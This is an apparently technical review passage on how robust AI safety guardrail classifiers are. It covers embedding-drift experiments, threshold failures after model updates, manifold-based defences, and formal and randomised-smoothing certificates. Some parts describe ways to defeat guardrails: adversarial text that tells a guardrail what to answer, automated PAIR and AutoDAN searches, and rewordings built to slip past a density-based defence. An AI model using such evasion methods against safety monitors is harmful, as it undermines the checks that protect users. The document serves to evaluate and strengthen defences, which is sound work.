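The attack-enhanced part of *POLY-GUARD* is an example of a harder test. Kang and colleagues start by adding text that claims the risk categories have changed, sets an unrelated reasoning task, or tells the guardrail directly what to answer. Two automated search methods, PAIR and AutoDAN, then repeatedly revise the added text, using the model's responses as feedback. Most of the 19 guardrails they tested remained vulnerable, though less so for the most severe kinds of harm. If that pattern is general,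 results from the blatant prompts that Bassani and Sanchez used may understate how often milder harm gets through. Running this kind of search on the guardrail after Gamma-Guard's adapters are in place, and repeating it with benign prompts, would test the repair much more severely than the 12 attacks did.

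## Perturbing the embeddings a classifier reads

Researchers can also change a text's embedding without changing the text. One reason is that updating a language model gives the same text a new embedding, which a classifier trained on the old embeddings may misjudge. Another is that some researchers treat a small change to an embedding as a stand-in for a small change to the text. One study claims that rotating the embeddings by about one degree makes a toxicity classifier perform no better than guessing, but its own formulas imply a much larger rotation for one kind of change and no such drop in performance for another.

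### Embeddings on a sphere

One way to build a classifier with little compute is to run each text through an existing language model and train a small classifier on the resulting embeddings. The language model's weights stay fixed, so people call the embeddings frozen. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), for example, trains a single linear layer on embeddings from OpenAI's 3-large model to detect hate speech.

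Some developers first divide each embedding $z$ by its length:

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z}{\|z\|_2}.$$

Every embedding then lies on a sphere of radius 1, so embeddings differ only in direction. The natural measure of a change is the angle between the old and new directions.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop-style test from March 2026, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues used this design on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They took the embeddings from two Qwen models, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion. They trained a logistic regression on 7,000 comments and kept 2,000 for testing.

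They then left the classifier alone and changed the embeddings in three ways, each with a size $\sigma$, and rescaled the result to length 1:

- *Gaussian drift* adds a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. It is meant to imitate training noise and rounding errors.
- *Fixed-direction drift* adds the same vector, of length $\sigma$, to every embedding, as fine-tuning might.
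- *Rotation drift* mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself, at an angle of $\sigma$ times 90 degrees.

The classifier's ROC-AUC is the probability that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. Sahoo and colleagues report that this fell from 85–90% to about 50%, the level of random guessing, at $\sigma = 0.02$, which they describe as a turn of about 1 degree. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and its confidence was at least 80% in 72% of its errors. A developer who monitored only confidence might well miss the failure.

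### How far the embeddings moved

The figure of 1 degree is right for a change whose total length is 0.02. In Gaussian drift, however, 0.02 is the size of the change in each coordinate, and the smaller model's embeddings have 896 coordinates. The whole change has a length of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60.$$

A random vector in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the embedding turns by about $\arctan(0.60)$, or 31 degrees. The larger model's embeddings, which are listed as having 1,024 coordinates, turn by about 33 degrees. $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.0006 to turn the smaller model's embeddings by 1 degree.

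The same $\sigma$ gives very different angles for the three kinds of drift. The table shows the angles at the reported collapse and at the largest $\sigma$ tested.

| Kind of drift | Length of change at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.60 | 31° | 77° |
| Fixed direction | 0.02 | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Rotation | 0.03 | 1.8° | 13.5° |

Comparing the three at equal $\sigma$ therefore compares perturbations of different sizes. Even at its largest, fixed-direction drift turns the embeddings much less than Gaussian drift does at $\sigma = 0.02$. Stating each budget as an angle would have made this obvious.

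The perturbation size at which the classifier collapses is also uncertain. The main experiment used eight evenly spaced sizes from 0 to 0.15, so the smallest nonzero size was about 0.021. If the classifier had already failed at that size, the experiment cannot show where between 0 and 0.021 the failure began, or whether it was sudden.

### Whether the ranking could have collapsed

Sahoo and colleagues explain the collapse with a ratio of signal to noise. They take a typical score to be 1 away from the decision boundary and the weight vector $w$ to have length $\sqrt{d}$. Gaussian drift then adds noise to the score with a standard deviation of about 0.6, and

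$$\text{SNR} = \frac{1}{d\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{896 \times 0.0004} \approx 2.79.$$

They place this just below an empirical threshold of about 3, under which classification degrades to chance.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 flips a verdict at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary only when it exceeds 1.67 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 5% of the time. The ratio of noise to distance therefore does not imply chance performance, which would be a 50% error rate on a balanced test.

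The confidence figures don't fit the derivation either. For a wrong verdict to have 80% confidence, the score has to end up 1.39 beyond the boundary, so the noise has to move it by 2.39, or about four standard deviations. Under the paper's assumptions, fewer than one in a thousand wrong verdicts would be that confident, but the paper reports that 72% were.

The noise in the actual scores must therefore have been much larger than the derivation assumes, at least for Gaussian drift. If the scores within each class follow a bell curve, lowering the AUC from 85% to 55% takes noise about eight times as large as the spread within a class.

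Standardisation, a step that the derivation leaves out, could explain the classifier's confident mistakes. Before training the classifier, Sahoo and colleagues subtract each coordinate's average from the embeddings and divide by its standard deviation. A coordinate that varies little is divided by a small number, which magnifies any noise in it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, notes that a few coordinates of a language model's internal vectors have very large values. If such coordinates accounted for 99% of an embedding's squared length, the others would have a typical size of only 0.003, and noise of 0.02 would be about six times as large as the values it disturbs. The classifier would then produce large, nearly random scores and so make confident mistakes.

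This account makes the Gaussian result plausible, but the result would then show that large noise makes a classifier fail, which is less surprising than the abstract's finding. Rotation could have a similar effect, because it can mix the large coordinates into the small ones.

Fixed-direction drift is harder to explain. Adding the same vector $\sigma v$ to every embedding changes every score by the same amount:

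$$w^\top(z + \sigma v) + b = (w^\top z + b) + \sigma\, w^\top v.$$

Suppose three comments score 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, with a threshold of 0, and the drift lowers every score by 3. All three now count as harmless, but their order is the same, and AUC depends only on the order. Standardisation can make the shift larger, but every score still shifts by the same amount. Rescaling to length 1 affects each embedding slightly differently, but at $\sigma = 0.02$ the difference is typically below 0.1%, so the AUC should hardly have changed.

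Accuracy could have fallen to 50% if the classifier gave every comment the same verdict, since the test was balanced. AUC would also be 50% if it were computed from those verdicts instead of the scores. This explanation is only a guess, because the paper's formula for AUC compares predicted probabilities. Resolving the discrepancy would require the code that produced the figures.

### What real model updates do

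Simulated drift is useful only if it resembles the drift that model updates cause. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of drift in production as an open question, which later studies of public models partly answer.

Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models, using prompts from XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, one tuned to follow instructions and one distilled (trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Distillation also rotated the vectors of individual prompts by about 16 to 38 degrees (cosine 0.96 to 0.79), a range that includes the 31 degrees of Gaussian drift.

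Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points on XSTest, and by −1.5 to +5.3 points on prompts from a different benchmark. Rotating the embeddings by 30 degrees evidently does not necessarily worsen a linear classifier's performance.

The effect on a classifier depends on how the embeddings move. Gaussian drift moves each embedding in its own random direction, so two nearly identical comments end up far apart. A model update applies one new function to all texts, so similar prompts tend to move together. Movement perpendicular to a linear probe's weight vector also doesn't change the probe's output. Tsatsos found that the probes kept 88% to 98% of the class separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angle alone. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

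Fine-tuning a model damages frozen probes more than rounding its weights does. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), rounding with a method that takes the activations into account lowered the probes' AUC by only about 0.6 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered it by 3.7 points, and a variant that adds LoRA to a rounded model lowered it by 5.7. These losses are real, but far too small to reduce the probes to chance.

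Gaussian drift was meant to imitate rounding errors, among other things, so the simulation looks much too harsh in that case. Sahoo and colleagues' second claim, that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless text about 20% harder to separate, is also doubtful. Their instruction-tuned and base models differ in size, so tuning may not be the cause. When Tsatsos compared models of the same size and trained a new probe on each, the two kinds of text were easier to separate in the instruction-tuned version in all four model families.

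### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A guardrail runs at a fixed threshold, so it can fail even when its AUC is stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of linear probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language model and kept the probes and thresholds. The table gives five of their 18 main comparisons. The first column of figures is the false positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, averaged over many random splits of the benign prompts.

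| Update | False positives, after ÷ before | Recall, before | Recall, after | AUC, before | AUC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
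| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

After the first update, the probe flagged 15.12% of benign prompts instead of 1.01%. After the fourth, it missed 63.5% of harmful prompts instead of 26.2%. The AUC fell by less than 0.6 percentage points in both cases, so a developer who checked only the AUC would not have noticed either change.

False positives at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the study's first phase, but in only two of the nine in the second. The phases also differ in the kind of update and in the prompt format, and Shire and Kim warn against attributing the difference in results to either one.

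They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the average benign prompt at the layer the probe used. Training for 25 steps on general instructions moved it by about 29 standard deviations, almost exactly perpendicular to the probe's weight vector. The same amount of training on a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, moved it by 51 standard deviations. That shift was also close to perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04, but it was long enough to move the average prompt about 2 standard deviations along the weight vector, the only direction that affects the probe's score. Recall at the frozen threshold rose by 27 percentage points after the safety training and by 4 after the general training.

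When the ranking has survived the update, the false positive rate is simple to correct. Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. In all nine comparisons where they report this, the rate returned to within about 2% of its target, without any new labels. Resetting the threshold corrects only the false positive rate, and recall is still limited to what the old probe can achieve on the new model at that rate.

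### Random drift is not an attack

An attacker would search for the smallest change that flips the verdict, but none of these studies of drift does. For a linear classifier, that change is parallel to the weight vector. Sahoo and colleagues assume in their derivation that the weight vector has length 29.9 and the score is 1. A change of length $1/29.9 \approx 0.033$ is then enough to flip the verdict, and it turns the embedding by about 2 degrees. Random noise that turns the embedding by 31 degrees flips the same verdict only about one time in twenty.

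A change of one or two degrees may therefore be dangerous, but only if someone chooses its direction. Random noise spreads over all 896 dimensions, so usually only about 1/30 of its length (the square root of 1/896) lies along the weight vector. A classifier that passes a drift test may still fail against a search limited to much smaller changes. Failing a drift test at 31 degrees also doesn't necessarily make a classifier inadequate for the updates it will encounter.

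### Whether any text produces the changed embedding

Most points on the sphere are not the embedding of any text of reasonable length, so an attacker who can only send text cannot choose an arbitrary point. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives about $10^{103}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Covering a sphere in 896 dimensions with patches of angular radius 2 degrees takes more than $10^{1300}$ patches, so nearly all of them contain no embedding of a 20-token text, let alone of one that reads as a harmful request.

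A test on embeddings is pessimistic because it can flag points that don't correspond to any text. If a search finds a point 2 degrees away that flips the verdict, the tester has learned that the classifier's verdict can change within that distance, but has not yet found an attack. A certificate that the verdict stays the same throughout a region of embeddings covers every text whose embedding falls inside that region.

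The sparseness gives little protection, however, because an attacker can use any text that keeps its harmful meaning and whose embedding scores below the threshold. The useful test is to reword or misspell a harmful prompt in many ways, compute the embedding of each version, and record how far it moved and how much of that movement was along the weight vector. If these changes lower the score much more than random drift of equal length does, the classifier has a weakness that drift tests will miss.

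### Altered texts among unaltered ones

Some defences assume that altered text can be detected by its unusual embedding. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, offer some evidence against this. They generated 10,000 sentences from templates for each of four classes: clean sentences, sentences with instructions added before them, sentences with instructions added after them, and sentences obfuscated with lookalike letters, invisible characters, emoji and fragments of instructions. They trained small language models to distinguish the four classes, and the models did so with over 99% accuracy.

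In one of these models, DistilBERT, obfuscated sentences were on average 24.3 units from clean ones. But the closest obfuscated and clean sentences were only 1.02 apart, less than the average of 1.71 between two clean sentences. Mashaido and Das conclude that obfuscated text can collapse onto the clean manifold even when the classifier labels it correctly.

The minimum over so many pairs depends on a single pair, so it is weak evidence of how common the overlap is. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with about 4% of the obfuscated sentences lying among the clean ones and the rest lying far away. If the classifier mislabelled those 4% as clean, its overall accuracy would be about 99%, close to the reported figure. The overlapping sentences may therefore be the classifier's ordinary mistakes. They may also have been barely altered, because the program applied each transformation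 at random. The study still shows that obfuscation alone doesn't guarantee an unusual embedding.

### Moving outliers back to the manifold

Dang and Ma (2025), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, built a defence on the assumption that altered texts have unusual embeddings. They first compared the embeddings of film reviews before and after TextFooler swapped words in them. The two groups differed on several measures. For instance, the estimated number of directions in which the data vary around a point averaged 23.7 for the original reviews and 28.2 for the altered ones. This difference is highly statistically significant, but a difference between averages does not show that a program can tell whether an individual review has been altered.

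Their defence works in three steps:

1. A model called a normalizing flow, which learns to turn simple random noise into realistic embeddings, estimates the probability density $p(z)$ at the embedding $z$ of each incoming text.
2. If $\log p(z)$ is below a threshold, the system treats the text as altered. It looks for the shortest path from $z$ to a point whose density is high enough, measuring length with a metric that it has also learned.
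3. The ordinary classifier then judges the corrected embedding. Embeddings above the threshold go to the classifier unchanged.

The table gives BERT's accuracy without and with the defence. SST-2 and Yelp contain reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. AG News contains news stories on four topics.

| Dataset | Unaltered text | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
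| SST-2 | 92.7% → 92.7% | 3.8% → 40.1% | 6.1% → 52.6% | 28.7% → 61.5% |
| AG News | 94.7% → 95.1% | 4.1% → 45.3% | 14.7% → 53.8% | 40.0% → 64.3% |
| Yelp | 95.2% → 95.3% | 5.4% → 48.5% | 5.2% → 54.0% | 29.6% → 63.2% |

The defence did not reduce accuracy on unaltered text, which is unusual. The strongest competing method, which discards the part of an embedding outside a learned "clean" subspace, lost 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on that text and did 4 to 6 points worse than the new defence under TextFooler. But even with the new defence, the attacks made the classifier misclassify 36% to 60% of texts.

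It is not clear how much of the gain comes from modelling the manifold. When Dang and Ma removed the part of the training that fits the density, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler fell from 53.8% to 32.6%, which is more than twice the undefended model's 14.7%. The training also includes attacked texts and pushes the classifier's output on their corrected embeddings towards its output on the originals. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary adversarial training.

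The attacks seem to have run against the defended model, since the average number of queries per success rose, for example from 116 to 586 for BERT-Attack on Yelp. But all three attacks are standard programs that use only the classifier's output. A search designed with knowledge of the defence would also compute $\log p(z)$ and keep only rewordings above the threshold, because the system passes those to the classifier uncorrected. Dang and Ma report no such search, but the sentences that Mashaido and Das found among clean ones suggest that it could find successful attacks.

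The method is harder to apply to a guardrail because harmful prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, whereas positive and negative reviews are both common and so both lie on the manifold that the flow learns. A flow fitted mostly to benign prompts might treat an unusual harmful prompt as an outlier and move its embedding to the nearest familiar region, which would probably be benign, and the classifier would then miss the harm. A developer would have to fit the flow to plenty of harmful prompts as well, and check how often the correction turns a right verdict into a wrong one.

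## What can be proved about a region of harmful inputs

To certify a region $R$ of harmful inputs, a tester has to prove that

$$f(x) > \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in R.$$

The usefulness of the proof depends on how the region $R$ is chosen. If $R$ is too small, it may contain only the tester's original prompt. If it is too large, it includes harmless prompts, and a good classifier should fail because it won't flag them. For text, researchers have defined regions both around embeddings and by the number of edited words or tokens.

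### Balls that hold almost no sentences

The simplest region is a norm ball around a prompt's embedding. Verification programs written for image classifiers can handle such a ball, but most points in it are not the embedding of any text. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presented a Python library that prepares text data and models for two of these programs, ERAN and Marabou. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), a fuller study from the same group, measured how few text embeddings the balls contain.

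The researchers trained two small filters for chatbots. One detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. Each filter receives a sentence as 30 numbers. The researchers put a cube (a ball in the L-infinity norm) around each sentence that the filter should catch, and used ERAN to try to prove that the filter labels every point in the cube correctly. They also generated misspelled and reworded versions of the sentences, 144,500 for the first filter and 11,209 for the second, and counted how many fell inside any of the cubes.

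| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: new versions inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: new versions inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ±0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The share proved was high for the small cubes, but it is misleading on its own. For medical questions, the cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 new versions. Cubes ten times as wide contained many more sentences, but in 30 dimensions their volume was $10^{30}$ times as large, and ERAN could prove almost nothing about them.

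### Boxes around reworded sentences

The last row of the table uses what Casadio and colleagues call semantic subspaces. They take a sentence, generate several altered versions and embed them all. They then rotate the embeddings and draw the smallest box that contains them. The rotation lines the box up with the directions in which the embeddings vary most, so it fits more tightly. The alterations were word-level edits for robot questions, such as a repeated word or a changed tense, and rewrites by Polyjuice for medical questions.

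On medical questions, ERAN proved ten times as many of these boxes as of the wide cubes, although the boxes held about the same share of new sentences and had about 200 times the volume. A region's shape evidently matters as well as its size. The gain on robot questions was much smaller. The columns for new versions count every region, including those that ERAN could not prove. Since ERAN proved fewer than 2% of the boxes for robot questions, the 47.67% is weak evidence of how many rewordings a proof covers.

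A proof can also fail because of the verifier. ERAN uses approximations, so it sometimes cannot prove a true statement. Marabou, which is exact, verified 11.69% of the same boxes for robot questions and 61.57% for medical ones. Training the filters on the worst points inside the boxes raised these figures to 45.12% and 82.24%. A third program, α,β-CROWN, verified 88.41% of the medical boxes for the same retrained filter. Simply adding the rewritten sentences to the training data did not help, and lowered Marabou's medical figure to 38.22%.

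Training on the boxes causes more false alarms. In a later experiment with more varied rewordings, it raised recall on altered robot questions from 71.86% to 94.66%, but precision (the share of flags that are correct) fell from 94.77% to 81.25%.

Even a successful proof leaves a problem that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. The proof covers points in the embedding space, and nobody can list the sentences that map to them. For example, a language model asked to reword a user's question about whether the chatbot is human instead produced one about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the new question's embedding falls inside the verified region around the original, the classifier is guaranteed to raise a false alarm. Similarly, it is guaranteed to miss any harmful sentence whose embedding falls inside a region proved to be classified as benign.

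The two datasets now form a benchmark called safeNLP, which was still part of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the field's competition for verifiers.

### The lowest score in a box

Kezins and colleagues applied the box construction to guardrails in May 2026. They certify only the last layer, $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$. The sigmoid never reverses an order, so the point with the lowest weighted sum also has the lowest score. In a box with centre $m$ that extends a distance $r_i$ either way in coordinate $i$, the lowest sum is

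$$z_{\min} = w^\top m + b - \sum_i |w_i|\, r_i.$$

The lowest sum in the box, $z_{\min}$, occurs at the corner where each coordinate takes its lower limit if its weight is positive and its upper limit if its weight is negative. The box passes if $\sigma(z_{\min}) > \tau$. The calculation is exact and takes about as much computation as scoring one prompt. Rotating the box does not change the result if the tester rotates the weights in the same way.

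For example, take two coordinates with weights $(2, -1)$ and no bias, and suppose that two harmful prompts map to $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 3)$. Their weighted sums are 2 and 1, so they score 0.88 and 0.73, above a threshold of 0.48. The smallest upright box that contains both runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 3 in the second. Its worst corner is $(1, 3)$, where the sum is −1 and the score is 0.27. That is below the threshold, so the box fails, although perhaps no text maps near that corner.

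If the tester rotates the box to align with the line between the two points, the box shrinks to that line. The lowest score on the line is 0.73, so the region passes. More generally, a weighted sum over the tightest convex region around a set of points is always lowest at one of the points. A tester can therefore certify that region for a classifier's last layer without constructing it, by checking that every known harmful prompt scores above the threshold. If a box fails even though all its prompts pass, the failure comes from the space it encloses outside the convex region.

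### Three classifiers that fail

Kezins and colleagues trained guardrails from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and built the regions from 10,000 harmful exchanges in TOXIGEN. They tried one box around all the exchanges and separate boxes around clusters of similar ones. Every configuration failed for every classifier. The table's last column shows how many of the 100 harmful evaluation items each classifier caught at the optimal threshold. The mixture column is explained below.

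| Classifier | Optimal threshold | Lowest score of a known harmful exchange | Boxes | Mixture coverage | Harmful items caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | All configurations fail | 55% | 86 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | All configurations fail | 90% | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | All configurations fail | 80% | 100 |

Kezins and colleagues report that some of the exchanges used to build the boxes score far below the thresholds, with the lowest scores between 0.002 and 0.070. They conclude that the failures reflect real mistakes and do not come only from empty corners in oversized boxes, like those in the example.

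The reply shows that the classifiers make mistakes, but it also makes the certificates redundant. Any region that contains a point scoring 0.002 must fail, whatever its shape and however tightly it fits. Running the classifier on the 10,000 exchanges would have revealed the same mistakes without any geometry. The separate boxes are harder to interpret, because the clustering algorithm can leave outlying exchanges unclustered. If it left out the low-scoring ones, those boxes may have failed because of empty corners.

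Some of the failures may also be correct classifications. In a trial with 9,900 of the exchanges, the single GPT-2 box captured 83% of new harmful items, but the reported precision of 56% implies that it also contained at least 44 of the 100 harmless items. A perfect guardrail would not flag those harmless items, so it would fail on this box. One of the two printed low-scoring exchanges is also a debatable miss, because it pairs a sexist prompt with an innocuous reply about news articles. A guardrail that judges the reply would be right to pass it.

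For Llama, the box captured only 23% of new harmful items. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to the larger model spreading harmful content over a wide and scattered region, but the number of dimensions probably explains much of it. A new item has to fall within the observed range in every dimension, and with 9,900 examples it has about a 0.02% chance of falling outside any given range. If the dimensions were independent, a new item would fall inside all 4,096 of Llama's ranges about 44% of the time and all 768 of GPT-2's about 86% of the time. The GPT-2 figure is close to what Kezins and colleagues found.

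### Probability under a fitted model

Their second construction replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds fitted to the harmful embeddings. A weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is itself Gaussian, so the weighted sums for each cloud $c$ have a known mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$. If $\pi_c$ is the cloud's share of the mixture and $t = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ is the sum that scores exactly $\tau$, the probability of a score above the threshold is

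$$P = \sum_c \pi_c\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_c - t}{s_c}\right).$$

In the two-point example, the weighted sums have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 0.48 corresponds to a sum of −0.08, which is 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the coverage is 99.9%. The region around the two prompts therefore fails when modeled as a box but passes almost entirely when modeled as a Gaussian, because the Gaussian gives little weight to the box's empty corner.

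Coverage is the probability that the classifier flags a point drawn from the fitted clouds, and it can differ widely from the share of real prompts flagged. Llama's coverage is 80%, yet it caught all 100 harmful evaluation items, which would be almost impossible if it missed one harmful prompt in five. BERT's coverage is 55%, but it caught 86. The clouds evidently do not match the real scores well, at least for these two models. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to use clouds that ignore correlations between coordinates, because fitting those correlations takes far more examples than there are dimensions. Counting how many of the 10,000 exchanges score above the threshold would be simpler and would not assume a bell curve.

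They repeated the tests with a "pessimistic" threshold, equal to the lowest score among the 100 harmful evaluation items. The boxes still failed, but BERT's coverage rose from 55% to 100% and GPT-2's from 90% to 98%. Llama's two thresholds are the same. The reported precision figures imply that, at the pessimistic threshold, BERT flags 59 of the 100 benign evaluation items and GPT-2 flags 83, so either guardrail would block most ordinary traffic.

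Both thresholds are based on only 100 harmful and 100 benign items. A classifier that catches all 100 harmful items could still have a true miss rate near 3%, at 95% confidence. Llama flagged 3 of the 100 benign items, which is consistent with a false positive rate from under 1% to over 8%.

The most serious limitation is that the proof starts at the last layer. It does not show that a reworded harmful prompt will land inside the certified region, because that depends on the billions of operations before that layer. The drift studies found that updating the underlying model moves the embeddings, so each update requires a new certificate. Kinds of harm that are missing from the construction set, such as help with weapons, have no region. When a box fails verification, nobody can turn the failing point back into text to check whether it matters.

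### Certificates for edited text

Other methods start from the text, so their guarantee covers the whole model. The oldest of these compute with ranges of values. The tester lists the permitted synonyms for each word, finds the range that their embeddings cover, and works out layer by layer which outputs the network could produce. If even the worst output is correct, the verdict holds for every combination of listed synonyms. Casadio and colleagues describe this approach as fast, but the ranges are loose and get looser in deep networks, so it is poorly suited to modern guardrails.

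Randomised smoothing changes how the guardrail decides, so the proof does not require looking inside the network. For each prompt $x$, the system runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies and averages the results to estimate $g(x)$, the classifier's expected output on such a copy. The smoothed guardrail flags the prompt if $g(x) > \tau$. A small edit to the prompt changes the distribution of the copies only a little, so it can lower $g$ only by a limited amount. This guarantee applies to the smoothed guardrail, not the original classifier. Because $g$ is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, usually 99% per input.

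There are several ways to alter the copies. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with others of similar meaning, while *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion. The arithmetic is easiest to follow when each token is hidden behind a mask with probability $\beta$. Suppose an attacker changes $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks hide all of them, and the copies of the old and new prompts are then indistinguishable. In the worst case, the classifier flags nothing when any changed token is visible, so

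$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and two changed tokens, the masks hide both tokens 1% of the time. If the classifier flags 99.5% of the copies of the original prompt, the certificate guarantees only that it will flag at least 0.5% of the copies of the changed prompt.

This bound is useful only if the threshold is tiny. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.000046, so a prompt counts as harmful if about 46 in a million altered copies do. The study turned several language models into harm detectors by changing their instructions, then smoothed them and certified them on 50 harmful AdvBench requests, with a million copies of each. When the copies were made by replacing tokens at random, GPT-4o's verdict was certified against 2.02 arbitrary token changes on average and Vicuna-7B's against 1.02.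 When they were made by changing characters at random, which is closer to misspelling, GPT-4o's verdict was certified against 3.84 character changes on average.

At a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average number of certified token changes fell to zero in six representative configurations. For masks, this follows from the formula, because with $\beta = 0.1$ one changed token stays visible 90% of the time, so the guaranteed score cannot exceed 0.1. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, and they caution that this does not establish a false positive rate for other traffic. A harmless prompt containing some alarming words might well look harmful in 46 of a million scrambled copies.

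For short requests, two tokens is close to the most a guarantee can cover. A request that names a harmful action and a target can become harmless if someone replaces those two words. A detector that still flagged it would be wrong, so a correct certificate for the original request can cover at most one arbitrary change. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens each request depended on and put the average ceiling at 2.12 changes, barely above the GPT-4o result. Better smoothing would therefore not extend the guarantee to a faithful paraphrase that changes a dozen tokens.

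The researchers also certified changes confined to a padded area after the first ten tokens of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the certified average was 6.41 token changes with $\beta = 0.25$ and infinite with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, the system replaces everything after the first ten tokens at random, so neither an edit nor a harmful request there can affect the verdict.

### Certificates for images with text

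The newest of these certificates for a safety classifier covers an image and a text prompt together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLaVA-Guard, concentrating on hateful memes whose image and caption each pass the guardrail alone but are flagged together. Certifying the image and the text separately is not enough, because a change within both perturbation budgets can still flip the joint verdict.

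For the image, the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If the guardrail flags a share $p$ of the noisy copies, the verdict is certain to hold for every change with an L2 norm below

$$r = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

Here too, much of the guarantee comes from the threshold. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, an image has a radius of zero under an ordinary majority vote ($\tau = 0.5$). Delattre and colleagues use the same threshold as Chen and colleagues, $\tau = 0.000046$, which gives that image a radius of 3.9.

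| Certificate | Image radius (L2) | Tokens added at the end | Arbitrary token changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 | 1.02 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 | 0.33 |

These figures are averages, and the joint image radius allows for one added token. Certifying jointly only slightly reduces the number of added tokens covered, but for most memes the joint certificate can't cover even one arbitrary token change. The averages also overstate performance on the full set of 400 examples, because they include only 100 for which at least one method could certify something. If the other 300 had no certificate, the joint average for added tokens across the full set would be about 0.8.

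The certified radius for images is also small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12, three times the certified radius. The certified region is a norm ball, so a rotated or cropped meme usually lies outside it.

These guarantees take far more computation than a check of the last layer. With 10,000 copies per input, the joint certificate took about 500 seconds on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and a faster version with smaller radii took 44 seconds. Chen and colleagues used 100 times as many copies. Running the smoothed guardrail also takes a lot of computation, because at a threshold of 0.000046 it must check about 22,000 copies of a borderline prompt to flag one on average. Kezins and colleagues needed only about four GPU-hours for all their experiments, including training the three classifiers, but their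 certificates don't cover changes to the text itself.

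## Measuring and reporting robustness by perturbation family

Certificates cover only small regions, so most claims about robustness to structured changes are based on test results. Testers can count the same results in several ways, and the choice can change a classifier's score by tens of percentage points.

### Counting the same verdicts in different ways

Suppose a tester has 300 harmful prompts and a classifier flags 270 of them as written, so its clean recall is 0.90. The tester searches the allowed rewordings of those 270 and, for 81 of them, finds one that gets past the classifier. The attack success rate is 81/270, or 0.30. The classifier flags every version tried of the other 189 prompts, so its robust recall is 189/300:

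$$\text{robust recall} = \text{clean recall} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}) = 0.90 \times 0.70 = 0.63.$$

The formula treats the unaltered prompt as one of its own variants. This is reasonable because an attacker whose original prompt gets through doesn't need to change it.

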